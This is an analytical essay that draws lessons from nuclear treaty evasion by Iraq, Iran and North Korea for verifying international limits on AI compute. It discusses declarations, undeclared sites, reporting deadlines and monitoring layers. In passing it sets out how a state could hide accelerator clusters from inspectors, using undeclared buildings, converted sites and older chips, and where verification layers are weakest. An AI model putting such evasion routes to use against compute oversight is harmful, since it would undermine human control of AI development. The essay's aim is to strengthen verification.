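# Lessons from Iraqi, Iranian, North Korean and Soviet treaty evasion for verifying limits on AI compute

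## What verification checks, and what an AI compute agreement would have to check

Arms control verification checks whether a state is keeping the limits it has accepted on weapons, or on the materials and equipment that go into them. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the Soviet Union each hid activities that an agreement banned or required them to report. Inspectors, intelligence services and sometimes the governments themselves later revealed much of what was hidden and how. This history is relevant again because researchers now propose international limits on compute, the computing power used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that wanted to break such a limit would have to hide specialised chips or what the chips were doing.

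### Correct and complete

Verification usually starts from a baseline declaration, a state's first full account of what it holds when an agreement begins. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out.

To check correctness, inspectors visit declared facilities, which are sites the state has reported and opened to the agreed checks, and compare what they find there with the records. To check completeness, they look for undeclared facilities, which are sites the state had a duty to report but did not. Inspectors have no list of these sites, which could be anywhere in the country.

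The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, has to answer both questions. It checks nuclear declarations through safeguards, which include accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. The IAEA says these safeguards are based on assessing correctness and completeness. For states with comprehensive agreements, its safeguards glossary lists three things to detect: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole. Diversion means moving controlled items from a declared facility to a prohibited use. The IAEA's definition also covers removal "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find material missing do not have to prove where it went.

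Completeness is much harder to establish. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Another 61 had accepted the same extra access, but the IAEA could vouch only for the material they had declared. An EU statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors in 2026 again gave 75, with the evaluation still open for 63. An open evaluation means that the IAEA has not yet confirmed that a state's list is complete, and is not an accusation.

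### The agreements behind the cases

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and bars all its other parties from acquiring them. Those other parties must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The governments that drafted the standard safeguards agreement rejected a proposal to limit the IAEA to checking what states declared, but for two decades that was mainly what it did. After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and access to help it find undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in 1997. States choose whether to join, and 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had done so by the end of 2024.

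The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspection system. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles, including where each side could build early-warning radars. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in the same year, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and a treaty in 1979 that never entered into force. None of these agreements provided for on-site inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, known as national technical means, and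 agreed not to interfere with the other side's or impede them by deliberate concealment.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons work. The IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, could inspect sites they chose as well as those Iraq declared. The usual term for a similar power in arms control treaties is "challenge inspection", which means an inspection of a suspect site, declared or not, at the request of a party or the inspectorate. But Iraq accepted the resolution's terms as a defeated country under sanctions, and it is hard to picture the United States or China signing anything like them.

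### Chips, clusters and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large set of stored numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in current models at hundreds of billions to trillions. In training, software sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

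No single chip could do this in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among AI accelerators, chips specialised for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A cluster is a set of accelerators under one operator's control that can share such work, and a data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, takes the same kind of chip. Accelerators are therefore dual-use, meaning they have both permitted and prohibited applications, and looking at the hardware does not show which is under way.

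Why build an agreement around chips at all? The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that speaks for the board's scientists and not for the UN, gives five reasons:

- Frontier models need compute, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- Large installations are physically detectable.
- Unlike data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are objects that a government can withhold.
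- Computing capacity can be measured.
- Few companies have it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach the same choice by elimination. They rule out counting electricity because it has too many other uses, and algorithms because they take up too little space.

The first two reasons hold only above a certain scale. As training methods improve, a given capability needs less compute, and a smaller installation is harder to find. Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed limit is likely to prevent violations indefinitely. They think verifiers could monitor frontier AI while defences catch up.

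Some proposals for limiting AI compute cap total operations (FLOP), and others cap processing speed (FLOP per second). A rule can also cap the number of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, have drafted an agreement with unusually specific limits. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The upper limit on training is strict enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train by the same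 paper's estimates.

Some rough arithmetic shows how the training limits and the chip limit fit together. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision; suppose a training run achieves half of that. Sixteen chips then need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about four years, to reach the prohibited level. They reach the monitored level in two weeks. A thousand hidden chips would pass $10^{24}$ in a little over three weeks (and in about half that time at 8-bit precision). So an inspectorate under this draft would have to worry about covert compute, meaning accelerators that a state keeps outside an agreement's monitoring, in quantities that are tiny by the standards of the industry.

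Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They define large-scale compute as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and suggest that a practical threshold might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. They also allow for rules other than a cap, such as requiring developers to test every frontier model for specified dangers before wide release. The choice of threshold determines what counts as evasion, because a site is undeclared only if the state had a duty to report it. A hidden cluster of 500 chips would seriously breach the previous scheme but would not matter under this one.

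### Four subgoals and six layers

The most developed account of what an inspectorate would have to establish is also the one by Baker and colleagues, a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review. They took a framework of the IAEA's as their starting point and adapted it to compute. If a verifier can confirm all four of the following claims, then no large-scale use of compute has broken the rules:

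- **1.A** The state really did the training or inference that it declared.
- **1.B** What it declared complies with the rules.
- **2.A** Nobody is using a declared cluster for large-scale work that is missing from the declaration.
- **2.B** There are no undeclared large-scale clusters, whether hidden in a known data centre, standing alone or scattered over many sites.

Subgoal 1.A concerns correctness. Subgoals 2.A and 2.B concern completeness and closely match the IAEA's second and third objectives. Diversion has no subgoal of its own, so a chip moved from a declared data centre to a secret one falls under 2.B. Subgoal 1.B has the weakest nuclear parallel, because an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while the tests meant to show whether a model is dangerous are still limited, as the paper acknowledges.

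A state that means to cheat needs to get past only one subgoal, and it will pick the one where it is least likely to be caught. If $p$ stands for the chance of detecting a violation under each subgoal, the strength of the whole regime is roughly

$$P \approx \min(p_{1A},\ p_{1B},\ p_{2A},\ p_{2B}).$$

A regime that catches 90 per cent of violations at declared clusters and 20 per cent of hidden clusters is, against a careful opponent, a 20 per cent regime. (The formula leaves out cost, and it leaves out a state that cheats a little under several subgoals at once.)

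The paper's remedy is redundancy, in the form of six "layers", each meant to cover all four subgoals by itself:

1. Security features inside the chips, which could keep a protected log of what each chip has done.
2. Network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, which show whether the declared work adds up to the activity measured.
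4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with personnel.
6. National intelligence activities.

If two layers are independent and each has an even chance of exposing a hidden cluster, the state has a one-in-four chance of getting past both. The last three layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues judge that the first three will probably remain possible to circumvent until many research problems are solved. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely about what it would take to develop verification hardware that rival states could rely on. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

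The technical layers also seem to offer less for 2.B than for the rest. Inspectors cannot attach a power meter to a cluster they haven't found. Such devices can help confirm that known chips are still where they should be, but they don't cover chips that were never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic in and out of a declared data centre, and treats 2.B as outside its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed schemes and found that they focus more on monitored facilities than on preventing chips from being diverted or finding those already hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a study of one possible hiding place, calls the detection of undeclared sites a critical challenge for such agreements.

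Koopmanschap and Barten also explain why the baseline declaration would matter so much. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, which the concentrated supply chain may allow, they would only have to search for hidden capacity among the chips that already existed when the agreement began. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the remaining roughly 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders.

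They conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become intractable as the threshold falls. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about detection, but they are writing about thousands of chips, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in chip tracking also deserves some caution, because they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

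### From the historical cases to compute

No treaty limits AI compute, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for the one they propose does not exist. The closest thing between the two leading AI powers is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the dialogue has no verification or enforcement and is not a form of arms control. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) mentions no limit on compute, and *US,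 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement.

Nobody has yet cheated on a compute treaty, so any lesson about hidden chips from a secret enrichment plant or a Soviet radar is an inference. To be useful, that inference has to rest on the condition that made the evasion work. Suppose a state kept a plant secret for years despite inspections. Perhaps inspectors could visit only the sites the state had declared. The agreement's text created that condition, and the drafters of an AI agreement could repeat it or avoid it. Or the process may have fitted into an ordinary building and given off almost nothing. Whether accelerators could be hidden in the same way depends on their heat, power supply and floor space, and drafters can't change those requirements.

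The test for each method of evasion is then whether compute meets the condition that made the method work. The answer may well be yes for a few hundred chips and no for a hundred thousand. The test cannot remove a bias in the evidence, which covers only programs that were eventually discovered.

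## Undeclared nuclear facilities in Iraq and Iran

In the 1980s Iraq ran a nuclear weapons program largely hidden from the IAEA inspectors who visited twice a year. Iran later built two enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, and told the IAEA about each only when construction was well under way. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, in uranium from the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both.

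### Secret sites, diversion and hidden work

A state can build undeclared facilities, divert material from a declared one, or hide undeclared work inside a declared one. Iraq built a large undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a crash program to divert the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors to make a first bomb, according to Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, but inspectors found the fuel intact after the war. At a Soviet-built reactor that the IAEA inspected, Iraqi technicians secretly produced about 3 grams of plutonium, using a fuel bundle meant only for display. Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* calls this a successful evasion of safeguards.

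Accounting works well against diversion because inspectors can compare what they find with a figure, but it doesn't help when material never entered the accounts. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* concludes that safeguards like the IAEA's should detect any significant diversion, and that clandestine stocks and production are the largest challenge. Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. Iraq's secret enrichment program could run on this uranium without using any of the material that inspectors were counting.

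### Iraq before 1991

The inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre just south of Baghdad. Thorne, a former member of the IAEA's safeguards staff, says Iraq had declared there two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. The rest was a large complex with hundreds of buildings, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States.

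After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq raised earth banks more than 30 metres high around the complex to protect it from low-flying aircraft. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 war, told PNNL that the banks also hid a whole development area from earlier inspectors, who came under heavy escort and never entered it. In remarks included in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), he said that Iraq did most of its clandestine development work there.

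Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, for which the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model text, but inspectors' routine access was much narrower than "comprehensive" suggests. Davis and Kay, who both served on the postwar inspection teams, point out that the IAEA safeguarded declared nuclear material, not facilities. If Iraq declared no material in a building, inspectors had no routine reason to enter it, even if it stood next to a reactor they visited twice a year.

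The IAEA had the authority to call for a special inspection elsewhere but had never used it. Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member requesting such an inspection in Iraq or offering data to justify one. National governments held most of the little information that existed about possible secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

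Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames a shared assumption that countries that joined the treaty would comply with it. As head of the IAEA's Iraq office, he had some interest in spreading the blame. The record partly supports his account. No government asked for an inspection, but the IAEA could have asked for one itself.

Work that began in Tuwaitha's laboratories moved to industrial plants elsewhere. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings at Tarmiya to Iraqi specifications, and Iraq then used the same plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, in the north. A plant at Al Jesira, near Mosul, prepared uranium for enrichment. Iraq planned to develop and produce the weapons at Al Atheer, south of Baghdad. The Washington Institute reports that the IAEA found thirty sites with nuclear activities in postwar Iraq, and that Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one of them, Tuwaitha.

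Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb vary. When the war began, 8 of the 70 separating machines planned for Tarmiya were running. Davis and Kay calculate that at full design performance the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Dillon and Baute give about 20 kilograms for Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat combined, though using partly enriched uranium as feed might have tripled the output. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced some 600 grams, at an average enrichment of 4 per cent. Iraq was therefore still well short of a weapon, but it had made this progress during a decade of regular inspections.

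Ash Sharqat also shows a gap in the law. Under the usual rule at the time, a state had to report a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iraq was in breach at Tarmiya, which already held uranium, but it probably had no duty to report Ash Sharqat, which had no separating equipment yet. On that reading, a government could secretly build an entire enrichment plant and stay within the rules until 180 days before the uranium arrived.

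### Why nobody looked for electromagnetic separation

Tarmiya used electromagnetic isotope separation. Machines called calutrons send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two can be collected separately. The United States used calutrons in its wartime bomb program and abandoned them once gaseous diffusion worked. Calutrons process uranium in batches and use a great deal of electricity.

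By the 1980s specialists considered calutrons obsolete. They expected a country that wanted a bomb to choose centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and need far less power. Davis and Kay describe the failure to consider calutrons as a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had chosen calutrons after inspectors had begun to uncover the program.

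Iraq had sensible reasons for its choice. It had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. The American wartime data were unclassified, and any research laboratory could buy the materials and components because no export rules covered them. Iraq also considered gaseous diffusion but rejected it, partly because the purchases might attract attention. Modern electronics also made the machines more reliable than the originals. Economy is rarely the main aim of a secret weapons program, and Thorne observes that when it is not, such improvements could transform the old process.

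This mistaken expectation made it hard to interpret visible evidence. During the war, analysts marked Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. The first inspection team went there in May 1991 and ruled out both, but noticed an enormous electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. The main hall stood between two buildings with about 130 one-megawatt transformers, fed by a 175-megawatt substation. Back at headquarters, a veteran of the American wartime program sorted the team's photographs into two piles, one for each stage of enrichment, and said the layout was typical of what he had worked on at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

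### Natanz and the 180-day rule

In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the deadline for reporting new plants. The deadline belongs to a state's subsidiary arrangements, a document in which the state and the IAEA settle how they will carry out a safeguards agreement. The relevant clause is Code 3.1. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) gives both versions:

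- **Original Code 3.1:** the state provides design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material enters the plant.
- **Modified Code 3.1:** the state provides preliminary design information as soon as it has decided to construct the plant or to authorise construction, whichever comes first.

States had to accept the change individually. By late 2002, according to the Washington Institute, Iran was the only one that had not.

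Iran was then building a pilot enrichment plant and a much larger commercial one at Natanz, in central Iran. It informed the IAEA of them in February 2003, after outsiders had exposed the site. PBS's *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations* (2009) calls the unannounced construction "perfectly legal". That seems right about the building work under the original rule, because Iran had not yet put uranium into the plant. Natanz was therefore secret at that stage, but not undeclared in the strict sense.

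That defence doesn't cover Iran's failure to report imported uranium, because states had to account for nuclear material whichever version of Code 3.1 they had accepted. Iran imported uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges process, in 1991 and did not tell the IAEA until February 2003, according to a Hudson Institute paper on the IAEA's findings.

The IAEA had also visited Iran four times since 1991 at the government's invitation, supposedly free to go wherever it liked. According to the Washington Institute, the two sides agreed the timing, sites and equipment in advance, and the IAEA declined to use satellite positioning devices that would have confirmed its staff were at the places they had asked to visit. Iran then cited the lack of findings as evidence of its compliance, although an open invitation is of limited use to inspectors who don't know which sites to visit.

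### Fordow and the dispute over the deadline

Iran accepted the modified code on 26 February 2003. On 29 March 2007, it wrote to the IAEA that it was going back to the original one. On 21 September 2009, it told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, about 20 kilometres north of Qom.

Inspectors examined the plant that October and found room for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 linked groups, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Much of the piping and electrical equipment was in place, but there were no centrifuges or nuclear material. Iran said it had wanted a backup in case someone attacked Natanz. Its passive defence organisation, which prepares protected sites, had handed over Fordow in the second half of 2007, when construction began. Iran expected to start operating the plant in 2011.

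Iran held that the original Code 3.1 applied. Under that rule, Iran did not have to report the plant, which was due to open in 2011, until 180 days before uranium arrived, so it considered its report early. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal".

The IAEA answered that neither party could suspend the subsidiary arrangements alone, because both had agreed to them. On this reading, the modified code had applied throughout, and Iran should have reported Fordow when it decided to build it, even if Iran's date of 2007 was correct. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran was "on the wrong side of the law". *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (Global Issues, 2009) reports his statement but argues that Iran had a legal case. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, reached the same conclusion as ElBaradei.

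In March 2009, before Fordow became public, the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board that Iran's return to the old 180-day deadline was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. But he found it difficult to conclude that this breached the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement only requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day deadline as meeting that requirement for some 22 years.

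Lawyers also disagreed about whether subsidiary arrangements bind anyone. In Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), Acton's view is that they are in essence contracts, while the legal scholar Dan Joyner thought they might have no legal force. The IAEA's position looks stronger on the narrow question of whether they are binding, since a deadline has little effect if one side can drop it by letter. Its position is weaker on what should follow from a breach. In 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code (IAEA report circulated by the UN Security Council, 2011). Iran was still refusing in 2024, according to FDD (2024), an advocacy group that favours pressure on Tehran.

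Iran's start date mattered because Iran did not deny that it had accepted the modified code between February 2003 and March 2007. If it decided on Fordow during those years, it broke the rule even on its own reading of the law. The dates line up as follows:

- **2002 to 2004:** commercial satellite images show construction at the site.
- **February 2003:** Iran accepts the modified code.
- **2006:** construction resumes. Several governments later tell the IAEA that design work on the plant began in this year.
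- **March 2007:** Iran says it is returning to the original code.
- **Second half of 2007:** Iran's stated start date for the enrichment plant.
- **September 2009:** Iran reports the plant.

The images don't show whether the early digging was for an enrichment plant. Iran said that Fordow was one of several protected centres it had already prepared, which would explain digging before there was any plan for enrichment. To check this, the IAEA asked for the original design documents and access to the project manager.

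More direct evidence came from Iran's nuclear archive, a collection of documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, studied part of the archive and found plans for an enrichment plant at Fordow, named Al Ghadir, from the Amad Plan, the weapons program that Iran pursued until 2003. If the documents are genuine, Iran intended the site for enrichment years before 2007, and for a different purpose from the one it gave the IAEA. Iran has called the archive a fabrication, and outsiders received the documents through a government hostile to Iran. But the documents fit the satellite images, and Iran's account can be true only if it made the decision in the few months after it renounced the rule.

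Iran had reason to fear attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow (Albright and Faragasso, 2025, *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*). Fear of attack could explain why a state would put a plant in a protected site, but it doesn't show that the plant's purpose was peaceful.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

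The new deadline was one of several reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's undeclared facilities. The IAEA grouped the reforms in a program called 93+2 and divided them by legal basis. The first part relied on authority the IAEA already had, while the second part needed new consent from each state and became the Additional Protocol.

Under the protocol, a state reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research that involves no nuclear material. It also reports on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, as NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) summarises. It must describe every building on a site that contains a declared facility, the requirement that responds most directly to Tuwaitha. Inspectors gain "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond those where the state has declared nuclear material. Smaller provisions, such as visas valid for at least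 a year and the use of satellite communications, make it harder for a state to delay an inspection with paperwork.

Baute believes that if inspectors had had these powers in 1991, they would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That seems plausible, because the buildings were on a site the IAEA already visited. The claim is harder to extend to Tarmiya, a separate site with an industrial cover story, because inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it. Reports on equipment might not have given them one, because a list of sensitive items covers only what its drafters think of, and nobody was thinking of calutrons in the 1980s.

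The protocol gives the IAEA selective access to certain locations, to assure itself that they contain no undeclared material or activity, but does not let inspectors search a country at will. Article 4, which PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* reproduces, bars the IAEA from checking a state's information "mechanistically or systematically".

Technology helps inspectors only a little in finding undeclared sites. According to the Washington Institute, wide-area air and soil sampling can detect a small enrichment plant from at most about 30 kilometres away, depending on the weather, and Iran is about three times the size of France. Baute found satellite images useful for preparing inspections in Iraq but far from sufficient to show whether nuclear work was going on. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from governments or people inside the program.

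They also depend on the state's consent. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran was not applying it when Fordow was revealed in 2009. Arms Control Wonk's *Parallel fuel cycles* (2009), a comment written that week, describes the plant as exploiting inspectors' inability to go beyond declared points.

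Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure where full safeguards and the Additional Protocol are both in force. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The newer system's record is encouraging, but a government planning a secret plant can decline to join or leave.

### What data centres would have to report

A compute agreement that sent inspectors only to declared data centres would repeat the pre-1991 design. Inspectors could count every accelerator in a declared hall and compare the logs with the power meters while the state trained a prohibited model in an undeclared building. That building could be on the same campus, because a large data centre campus may have several halls with different operators. As a partial remedy, the agreement could copy the protocol's rule for sites and require the state to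 describe every building on a campus where it declares any accelerators.

For buildings elsewhere, the agreement would need a duty to report construction. A state that means to cheat won't report its hidden site, but if others find the site, they can prove a violation. Iran's silence about Fordow violated the modified Code 3.1. If the original code had clearly applied, finding the half-built plant in 2009 would have exposed nothing illegal, and other governments would have had to argue about Iran's intentions. The duty matters even more for compute, because a data centre under construction looks much the same whatever its owner plans to run there.

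If the duty to declare a data center began a set number of days before its chips arrived, the equivalent of the 180-day rule, a state could put up the building, connect the power and install the cooling without telling anyone. It would then have only the servers left to bring in. The decision to build is a better starting point, but outsiders can rarely date it, as the dispute over Fordow showed. Drafters could add events that leave a record outside the government's files, such as breaking ground or contracting for a large power connection, and start the duty at whichever comes first.

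The duty to declare new sites would also have to cover conversions of existing ones. Iran said it had built its Fordow plant in tunnels dug for another purpose. A warehouse or an ordinary data centre could similarly be converted into a training site, and a rule covering only construction would miss it.

A reporting duty for buildings also needs a minimum size, or every office server room would fall under it. Suppose the threshold were one megawatt of electrical capacity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, so a site just under the threshold could hold about 700. On the assumptions used earlier for Scher and colleagues' draft, those chips would take

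$$\frac{10^{24}}{700 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 33 days, to reach the prohibited level of training. A building rule therefore can't enforce a limit as strict as theirs, and the duty to report would have to follow the chips themselves. It would suit the much higher thresholds that Baker and colleagues discuss.

Iraq's use of calutrons suggests that limits on AI compute should cover older chips as well as the latest accelerators. Otherwise, a government willing to waste electricity could evade the limits by using a larger number of older chips, much as Iraq used a method that everyone else had given up. The site would be larger and use more power, which should make it easier to find but might not be enough to reveal its purpose. Tarmiya was also large and used a lot of power, and analysts who had seen it still mistook it for something else.

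The treaty itself should state whatever deadline the drafters choose. The IAEA put its stricter rule in a subsidiary document but left the loose phrase "as early as possible" in the main agreement, and Iran exploited the difference.

Governments may object that declaring their data centres would give adversaries a list of targets. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. These are good precedents for countries that don't expect an attack or can deter one, but they will be less convincing to a government that has seen Natanz and Fordow attacked.

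Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system, provided its powers can be extended quickly when the political will appears. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But inspectors visited Iraq during about a decade of secret work before governments saw the need for stronger powers, and the Board didn't approve the protocol until 1997. A compute agreement could hardly work with the same delay, because the computing power behind frontier models grows so fast.

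## Incomplete declarations in North Korea and Iraq

A state can report every site truthfully, let inspectors into all of them, and still understate what it made or bought before they arrived. This baseline problem arises because inspectors did not observe production and purchases before the agreement, so their accounts have to start from the state's own figure. If that figure is too low, the accounts omit the difference, and every later check will balance without it.

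North Korea and Iraq both gave inspectors false, incomplete declarations in the 1990s. North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, while in Iraq inspectors relied largely on records of what the country had bought.

### North Korea's hundred grams

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. By then the country had been running a reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear complex for six years. Some of the uranium in a reactor's fuel turns into plutonium as the reactor runs. To use the plutonium in a weapon, a state has to dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing.

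North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated gram quantities of plutonium in a laboratory experiment in 1975. It said that its newer plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, had reprocessed fuel only once, in the spring of 1990, and had recovered about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. That is far too little for a bomb, and *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) calculates that it would have taken about 70 of the roughly 8,000 rods the reactor could hold.

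Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium. The IAEA used a method developed for postwar Iraq that could analyse a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is $10^{-15}$ grams). Inspections began in May 1992, and by July the results already conflicted with the declaration.

**The dates were wrong.** Reprocessing removes americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. One isotope, plutonium-241, then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. If a sample contains $x$ grams of americium-241 and $y$ grams of plutonium-241, it started with $x + y$ grams of plutonium-241. The time $t$ since separation follows from

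$$y = (x + y)\,e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{x + y}{y},$$

where $\lambda$, the decay constant, is about 0.05 per year. After one year, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has become americium. After two years it is 9 per cent, and after three, 14 per cent. If North Korea had separated plutonium in the plant only in the spring of 1990, all the samples should have pointed to that date. They pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

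The solvents that the operators had used to clean the glove boxes could in theory have removed more of one element than the other and shifted the apparent dates. The IAEA therefore also took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and Albright reports that these samples showed the same kind of inconsistency.

**North Korea's separated plutonium did not match the plutonium in its reprocessing waste.** The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Reprocessing doesn't change that share, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If the separated plutonium and the traces in the waste came from the same rods, they should have had the same composition. The mismatch implied that North Korea had processed other fuel as well.

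The IAEA calculated from the isotope ratios that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed. More irradiation produces more plutonium in each tonne of fuel, so the declared plutonium total was probably too low.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had become mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. It supplied few operating records to support either claim. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those in the glove boxes. The 1975 experiment is an especially weak explanation for the glove-box discrepancies, because North Korea did it in a different laboratory. Construction of the Radiochemical Laboratory, which housed the glove boxes, began only around 1987, according to an IAEA fact sheet.

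### Grams or kilograms

The samples were strong evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it declared. They could not show how much, because a swipe sample reveals the age and composition of plutonium but not the amount that passed through the glove box. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) leaves open whether the undeclared amount was "grams or kilograms".

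Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel than it declared from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have added at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. Or it might have removed more rods from the main reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

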